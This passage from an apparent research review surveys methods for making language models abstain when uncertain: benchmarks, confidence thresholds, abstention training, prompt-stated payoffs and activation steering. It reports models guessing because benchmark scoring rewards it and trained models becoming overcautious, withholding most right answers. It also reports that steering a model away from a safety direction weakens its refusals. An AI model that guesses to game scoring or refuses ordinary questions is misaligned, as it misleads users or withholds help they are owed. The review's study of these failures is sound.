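| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5 32B | 0.591 | 0.562 | −10 | +29 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5 9B | 0.533 | 0.755 | −12 | +42 |
| ALFWorld, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.293 | 0.768 | +30 | +83 |

On ALFWorld, the step number predicted failure much better than the agents' own forecasts did. Successful runs tend to finish early, so a long run is more likely to fail, which the forecasts didn't reflect. Llama's forecasts of success were worse than guessing because they tended to be higher in runs that failed. Lin and colleagues tested a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, only on HotpotQA, where its forecasts separated successful runs from failed ones better than the step number did. But they were overconfident throughout, by 25 points early on and 61 points in the few late steps.

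In ALFWorld, a planning program could identify the first step that took the agent further from its goal. This step came about 35% of the way through a run for Qwen and 20% for Llama, and both models' average confidence in it was about 0.85. The agent later recovered in roughly 60% of these runs, but only 10% of Qwen's and 8% of Llama's succeeded. Lin and colleagues conclude that the agents had used too many of their steps recovering.

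Rescaling the forecasts using runs with known outcomes fixed their calibration but not their ranking. For Llama, the rescaled forecast was about 11% at nearly every step, whether the run was going well or badly. An agent relying on this forecast, with the threshold of 0.8 from the earlier example, would abandon every task at the start, including the 32% that Llama completed.

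## How well do language models abstain in practice?

Abstention depends on whether an answer would be right, while a safety refusal depends on whether it would be harmful. A model that refuses to explain how to pick a lock, for example, may know how to do it. The two are easy to confuse because both may begin with "I can't answer that", but a system can need to abstain more often and refuse less often, or the reverse.

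Abstention also covers two situations. Some questions have no definite answer as asked, so every model should abstain on them and a tester can label them in advance. Other questions have an answer, but a particular model would get it wrong. The tester can judge an abstention on these questions only by finding out what the model would otherwise have said.

### Different scores for wrong, unanswerable and unsafe responses

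In *Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations*, Tomani, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) ran an early test covering all these cases on the base and chat versions of Llama 2. Besides semantic entropy, they tried the surprise of a single response, summed over its tokens, and a count of hedge words such as "perhaps" and "maybe". The table gives AUROCs for the chat versions.

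| What the score should pick out | Semantic entropy | Surprise of one response | Hedge words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers (average of five datasets) | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Unanswerable questions (SelfAware) | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| Unsafe responses (AttaQ) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| Unsafe responses (AutoDAN) | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.41 |

No score worked for everything. Semantic entropy was the best at detecting wrong answers, although it failed on school mathematics (0.43). Withholding the 25% of TriviaQA answers with the highest semantic entropy raised accuracy from 84.4% to 92.6%.

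Hedge words did not help to find wrong answers, but they were the best sign of an unanswerable question, such as which colour of iPhone Einstein preferred. A chat model may give the same cautious reply to such a question in every run, so the entropy of its answers is low. A threshold on the number of hedge words identified about half of the unanswerable questions, but it also withheld answers to 10% of the answerable ones.

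The surprise of a response was the best sign that it was unsafe, but only in the chat model. In the base model, its AUROC was 0.43 on AttaQ and 0.54 on AutoDAN. The chat model responded safely to about 92% of these prompts, which were designed to elicit harmful text. A stock refusal is probably short and predictable, while a harmful reply is longer and so accumulates more surprise. If so, the score detects a departure from the usual refusal rather than doubt about the facts. Every prompt in this test was adversarial, so the results don't show how many ordinary answers the same surprise threshold would withhold.

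### Questions without a definite answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets, with over 35,000 unanswerable questions and answerable ones for comparison. It excludes safety refusals and groups the questions into six overlapping kinds, which the table illustrates with invented examples.

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Is there life on other planets? |
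| False premise | Why did Einstein prefer a white iPhone? |
| Stale | Who won last weekend's match? |
| Subjective | Which city is the best to live in? |
| Underspecified context | How many apples does Tom have left? (with the story missing) |
| Underspecified intent | Who is the president of this country? |

For mathematics and science, Kirichenko and colleagues took questions from well-known benchmarks and deleted everything before the final sentence. They counted a response as an abstention if it admitted ignorance, added caveats or pointed out what was missing. Llama 3.1 8B classified the responses, and its labels matched human labels 88% of the time. The main score is recall, which measures how often a model abstained on questions that called for it. They also measured precision, but models rarely abstained when they shouldn't have.

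Recall ranged from almost perfect on a set of questions about known unknowns to almost zero on a medical dataset, MediQ. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 32B had the best averages, but no model led on every dataset. Size made almost no difference, since Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters had similar averages. More accurate models did not always abstain better, and on questions about events after the training data ended, they tended to abstain less.

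Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the chat models they were built from and found that reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average. Abstention also fell in mathematics and science, the subjects of that training. The reasoning models often invented details missing from the question, and they sometimes gave a definite answer after expressing uncertainty in their written reasoning. Giving them more tokens to reason with made them more accurate on answerable questions but generally reduced abstention further.

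*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports a similar gap, in which reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but don't use it to abstain. So part of the problem is that these models don't decline questions they recognise as impossible. A well-written system prompt increased abstention in AbstentionBench, though Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that it fixes the underlying weakness.

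These results are from models released in 2024 and early 2025, so current models may score differently. The researchers checked their automatic judge against human labels only on responses from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, neither of which is a reasoning model.

### Recognising why an answer is doubtful

AbstentionBench gives the same credit for "I don't know" as for a useful clarifying question. *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (2025) objects that a model should find the cause of its uncertainty and do something about it. Its benchmark, ConfuseBench, assigns causes by testing what would fix the answer:

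- If the model answers wrongly even with documents that contain the answer, the cause is insufficient ability.
- If it fails after the researchers change the set of documents, the cause is a missing document.
- If it fails on a vague version of the question but succeeds once the question is clarified, the cause is ambiguity.

This closely matches what Nguyen-Hien and colleagues propose, since each label identifies the information that would have removed the uncertainty. The labels also depend on the model, because a question beyond one model's ability may be easy for another. However, some of the ambiguous questions come directly from AmbigQA, so their labels are based on human judgement about the wording rather than a test on the model.

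*Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) measures whether models can identify why they cannot answer. When a model abstains, it must output a marker that shows whether the problem lies in the question or in its own knowledge. Larger closed models generally did better, but even the best ones struggled to tell the two apart reliably. Accuracy on ordinary questions did not consistently predict this ability, and models with a thinking mode on were often worse at it despite their strong reasoning. A system that relied on the model's diagnosis would therefore sometimes ask the user for a fact that it should have looked up.

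### Scoring that rewards guessing

Many benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this scoring helps explain why models guess. Any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining, so the threshold in Chow's rule is 0.

For example, suppose two models each know the answers to 60 questions out of 100. The first abstains on the remaining 40, while the second guesses and gets four of them right. The second model scores 64 points and the first scores 60. If each wrong answer lost a model four points, as in the earlier example, the first would still score 60, but the second would score −80.

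Kalai and colleagues show that a model trained to imitate text will make errors even if the text contains none, because some facts follow no pattern. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could replace these errors with "I don't know", but developers optimise models for benchmarks that penalise abstention. Kalai and colleagues want to change how the main benchmarks are scored, because the many that reward guessing would outweigh a few separate tests for hallucination.

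The arithmetic is certain, but the claim that it explains how models behave needs evidence. Kirichenko and colleagues provide some from Tülu 3, a series of models whose developers released a version after each stage of training. Abstention fell in the last stage, when the developers rewarded answers that a program could verify. Kalai and colleagues would predict this if abstaining earned no reward, though the evidence comes from only one series of models.

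### Stating a reward for abstaining

A developer can also state a different scoring rule in the prompt. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tells the model that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1 and "I don't know" earns 0.4. An answer with probability p of being right is then worth 2p − 1 points on average, so the model should answer only if p is above 0.7. The prompt also asks for a confidence score and lists five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence.

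Whenever the model abstained, Zong and colleagues asked for its best guess anyway, which showed whether it had withheld a right or wrong answer. The table gives coverage and then the error rate among the answers given on PopQA, a question set that includes many obscure facts.

| Method | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 97% / 53.3% | 99.9% / 44.4% | 96.3% / 68.3% |
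| Prompt allows "I don't know" | 29.0% / 22.0% | 70.4% / 32.5% | 0.2% / 12.1% |
| Threshold on stated confidence | 56.4% / 32.3% | 70.6% / 33.0% | 44.7% / 57.1% |
| I-CALM | 56.4% / 35.5% | 70.6% / 32.2% | 44.7% / 51.5% |

Simply allowing models to answer "I don't know" has unpredictable effects. It made Llama decline nearly everything but had a much milder effect on Gemini. I-CALM gave usable coverage on all three models. At the same coverage, however, it was clearly better than a plain threshold on stated confidence only for Llama. The threshold did better for GPT-5 mini and almost as well for Gemini.

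All three parts of the prompt affected how often GPT-5 mini answered. Removing the payoffs raised coverage from 56% to 76% and the error rate from 36% to 43%. Removing the principles had a similar but smaller effect. Removing the request for a confidence score lowered coverage to 25%, and the model withheld many more right answers.

These results only partly support Kalai and colleagues. Giving explicit credit for abstention made models abstain more, and more selectively, but they weren't maximising their expected points. A well-calibrated model that answered only when its probability of being right was above 0.7 would have an error rate below 30%, and none of the three models did. In a further test of GPT-5 mini, Zong and colleagues raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 point to 100. The model should then have answered only when it was more than 99% sure, but its coverage stayed at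 about 69% and its error rate at about 42%. When they instead offered 40 points for abstaining, no answer was worth giving, yet the model still gave about two thirds of the answers it would have got right.

An operator therefore can't set the threshold for abstaining by stating the true penalties in the prompt. The test also doesn't show whether scoring during training causes guessing, because I-CALM doesn't change the model's weights.

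### Checking whether the answer is stable

*Second Guess* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) describes a system that decides when to abstain without asking the model how confident it is. The system poses a multiple-choice question with four options, then repeats it with "I don't know" inserted at random among them. If the model's choice changes at all, the system abstains. Otherwise, it gives the model's answer.

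They tested four models with two to eight billion parameters on 100 questions from each of four datasets. The table combines all 1,600 results.

| | System answers | System abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Original choice right | 807 | 149 |
| Original choice wrong | 322 | 322 |

With the method, models answered 71% of the questions, and the error rate among their answers fell from 40% to 29%. The method caught exactly half of the errors, and the model repeated the other half. It helped most on difficult questions. On the easiest dataset, the most accurate model gained nothing when withholding a right answer counted as heavily as giving a wrong one.

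The models chose "I don't know" in only 32 of the 471 cases where the system abstained. In the other 439 they switched to a different answer, so the extra option worked mainly as a disturbance. This may be partly because inserting it can change the letters of the options that follow. Adding an irrelevant fifth option, or just reordering the original four, might work as well. The main comparisons, with entropy thresholds and with asking the model to check its own answer, don't isolate the effect of the new option.

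Second Guess needs only two runs. Fine-tuning the models on similar questions made entropy thresholds nearly useless, but Second Guess kept most of its benefit. However, the models answered without written reasoning, and Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal expect smaller gains with stronger models.

### Training a model to abstain, or filtering its answers

Developers can also train a model to abstain. R-Tuning finds questions that the model gets wrong and trains it to reply "I don't know" to them. TruthRL uses reinforcement learning, in which the model generates responses and training favours those with higher rewards. The reward is 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and, by default, 0 for abstaining. A third method, UCPO, adjusts the rewards during training.

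In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ask whether models trained to abstain are better at deciding when to abstain or just better at answering. Each trained model has a fixed coverage, so they compare it with an external confidence threshold set to give the same coverage. They then calculate how much of the difference in errors comes from abstention and how much comes from answering.

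Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. After training, it abstains on 30 questions, of which it would originally have got 24 wrong. Training also corrects five more errors than it introduces. That leaves 40 − 24 − 5 = 11 errors in 70 answers, an error rate of 15.7%. A filter that withheld the same 30 answers without improving the others would leave 16 errors, or 22.9%. The general formula is

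r = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) × G_dis

where r is the error rate among the answers given, r₀ the original error rate and c the coverage. G_ans is the net number of corrected answers divided by the number of answers given (5/70 here). G_dis is the share of withheld answers that were originally wrong (24/30).

Zhang and colleagues applied this to three models with seven or eight billion parameters on Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA. Of the questions that the models trained with TruthRL declined to answer, the original models would have answered 84.3% incorrectly. When the original models abstained based on a threshold on semantic entropy, the figure was 84.6%. The models trained with TruthRL had the lower error rate because they had also learned to answer more questions correctly.

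Their method, TAPS, therefore trains the model only for accuracy and uses a separate confidence score to decide when to abstain. The confidence score that worked best overall came from a probe trained to predict whether an answer is right. The table gives error rates at the coverage of each trained model, averaged over the nine combinations of model and dataset.

| Abstention training | Average coverage | Error rate with this training | Original model, semantic entropy threshold | TAPS with a probe |
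|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 43% | 29.0% | 23.6% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 56% | 26.9% | 31.3% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 41% | 32.0% | 24.6% | 22.6% |

A threshold on the untrained model already beat R-Tuning and UCPO. The comparison with TruthRL was much closer. Across three versions of TruthRL, TAPS's error rate was 1.5 percentage points lower on average, but this lead came entirely from Qwen3 8B. On the other two models, its error rate was 0.3 points higher.

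The clearer advantage of TAPS is that an operator can change its coverage by moving the threshold. Zhang and colleagues retrained TruthRL with rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 for abstaining. A model that maximised its expected reward would answer only when its probability of being correct exceeded 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 respectively, so its coverage should fall as the reward rises. In eight of the nine combinations, coverage varied by less than five points, and it sometimes rose with the reward. With the highest reward, the error rate still averaged 28%, when it should be below 25% if the model's probabilities are accurate and it answers only above 0.75. Changing the reward in training therefore gave little more control over coverage than changing the penalty in I-CALM's prompt.

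TAPS needs labelled answers to train its probe. Training for accuracy often weakened the model's own confidence signals, especially in Llama 3.1 8B, so the operator has to refit the probe after each round of training. Zhang and colleagues tested TAPS only on short factual questions.

### The cost of abstaining too often

A method can lower a model's error rate while also withholding many right answers. The published results let us compare how many right answers three of these methods withheld.

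| Method and test | Errors withheld | Right answers withheld | Right answers lost per error withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, 25% of answers withheld (TriviaQA) | 64% | 18% | 1.5 |
| I-CALM with GPT-5 mini (PopQA) | 64% | 19% | 0.25 |
| Second Guess (four small models) | 50% | 16% | 0.46 |

The first two methods were about equally good at separating errors from right answers, but semantic entropy lost six times as many right answers for each error it caught, because the questions differed in difficulty. The Llama 2 chat model got 84% of its TriviaQA questions right, so even a small share of its right answers was a large number. GPT-5 mini would have got only about 45% of its PopQA questions right.

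If a right answer earns 1 point and an abstention earns 0, withholding answers is worthwhile only when the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds the figure in the last column. All three methods are worthwhile at a penalty of 4 points, but at 1 point the semantic entropy threshold would leave users worse off. As models improve, the same detector withholds more right answers for each error it catches, because the models make fewer errors and give more right answers.

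Training can also make a model too cautious for a given purpose. On PopQA, the two Qwen models trained with TruthRL answered only about 20% of the questions, and about 30% of those answers were wrong. Zhang and colleagues cite Che and colleagues (2026), who trace this tendency to settle at a narrow, low coverage to how the training works.

### Can one kind of withholding be adjusted alone?

A developer who wants a model to decline fewer ordinary questions needs to know whether the change would also weaken its safety refusals. To investigate this, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, examined the activations of Qwen3-4B and compared three reasons for withholding an answer: an unclear question, missing knowledge and a conflict with human values.

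For each reason, they built pairs of prompts that differ as little as possible. For example, a question about when the film *Casino Royale* came out is ambiguous, but adding "2006" makes it clear. For missing knowledge, they replaced a real book or person with a fictional one. They averaged the activations over 64 prompts of each type and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction in the space of activations. Adding this direction while the model runs should make it abstain more, and subtracting it should make it abstain less.

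Both interventions worked in the middle layers of the network, except that the model already refused every harmful request, so adding the human-values direction couldn't raise that rate. Random directions had no effect. The directions also affected one another's behaviour:

- Changing the direction for unclear questions also changed how often the model abstained for lack of knowledge, but left safety refusals alone.
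- Changing either of the other two directions affected all three kinds of withholding.

In one case, Itai and colleagues asked the model who played an invented film character, and it correctly answered that it didn't recall her. After they subtracted the safety direction, it named a fictional actress.

Itai and colleagues attribute this to a component that the directions share. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. At the most effective layers, it was 0.19 between missing knowledge and human values, 0.16 between unclear questions and missing knowledge, and 0.09 between unclear questions and human values. These values are low, but two random directions in a 2,560-dimensional space would typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. The interventions were also large. Moving 16 units along the safety direction moves the activations about 3 units along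 the direction for missing knowledge, and moves of 2 to 4 units were sometimes enough to change the model's behaviour.

This suggests that a developer could make a model ask for clarification more often without affecting its safety refusals. Reducing unnecessary abstentions on factual questions is riskier, and Itai and colleagues warn that it may weaken safety behaviour. They tested two small models, using prompts constructed in the same way as those that defined the directions. They intervened directly on activations, so it's unclear whether ordinary training would have the same side effects. A threshold applied outside the model avoids the problem because it leaves the activations unchanged.

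### Which systems measure the cause of the uncertainty?

Most of these systems decide from a total score, whatever the source of the doubt.

| System | What decides whether to abstain | Measures a particular source? |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds of Tomani and colleagues | Entropy, surprise or hedge words | No, but a different score suits each task |
| R-Tuning, TruthRL, UCPO | The trained model's own response | No |
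| TAPS | A probe, semantic entropy or another confidence score | No |
| I-CALM | The model's own choice, after stating its confidence | No |
| Second Guess | Whether an extra option changes the answer | Yes, sensitivity to the prompt |

Second Guess comes closest to measuring prompt uncertainty, since both versions of the question have the same right answer. But it compares only one answer to each version, so if the model samples its answers at random, a difference between them could come from the prompt or from ordinary variation between runs. None of the five includes a measure of whether the request is ambiguous, or uses a forecast of the model's behaviour, such as one from the probes that Ashok and May trained to predict abstention before the first token.

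*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) finds that uncertainty scores for Gemma 3 12B are lower on ambiguous questions than on questions it gets wrong, because the model often settles on one interpretation. With an abstention threshold set to catch wrong answers, the model would therefore still answer many ambiguous questions. For some models, confidence stated in words detected ambiguity better than these scores did.

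The tests give developers little reason to measure the cause of a model's uncertainty. In the main experiments on TAPS and I-CALM, every question has an answer that a checker can verify, and the system can only answer or abstain. By Chow's rule, the system then needs only the probability that its answer is right. Measuring ambiguity could improve the estimate of that probability, but the system would get no credit for asking the user what they meant.
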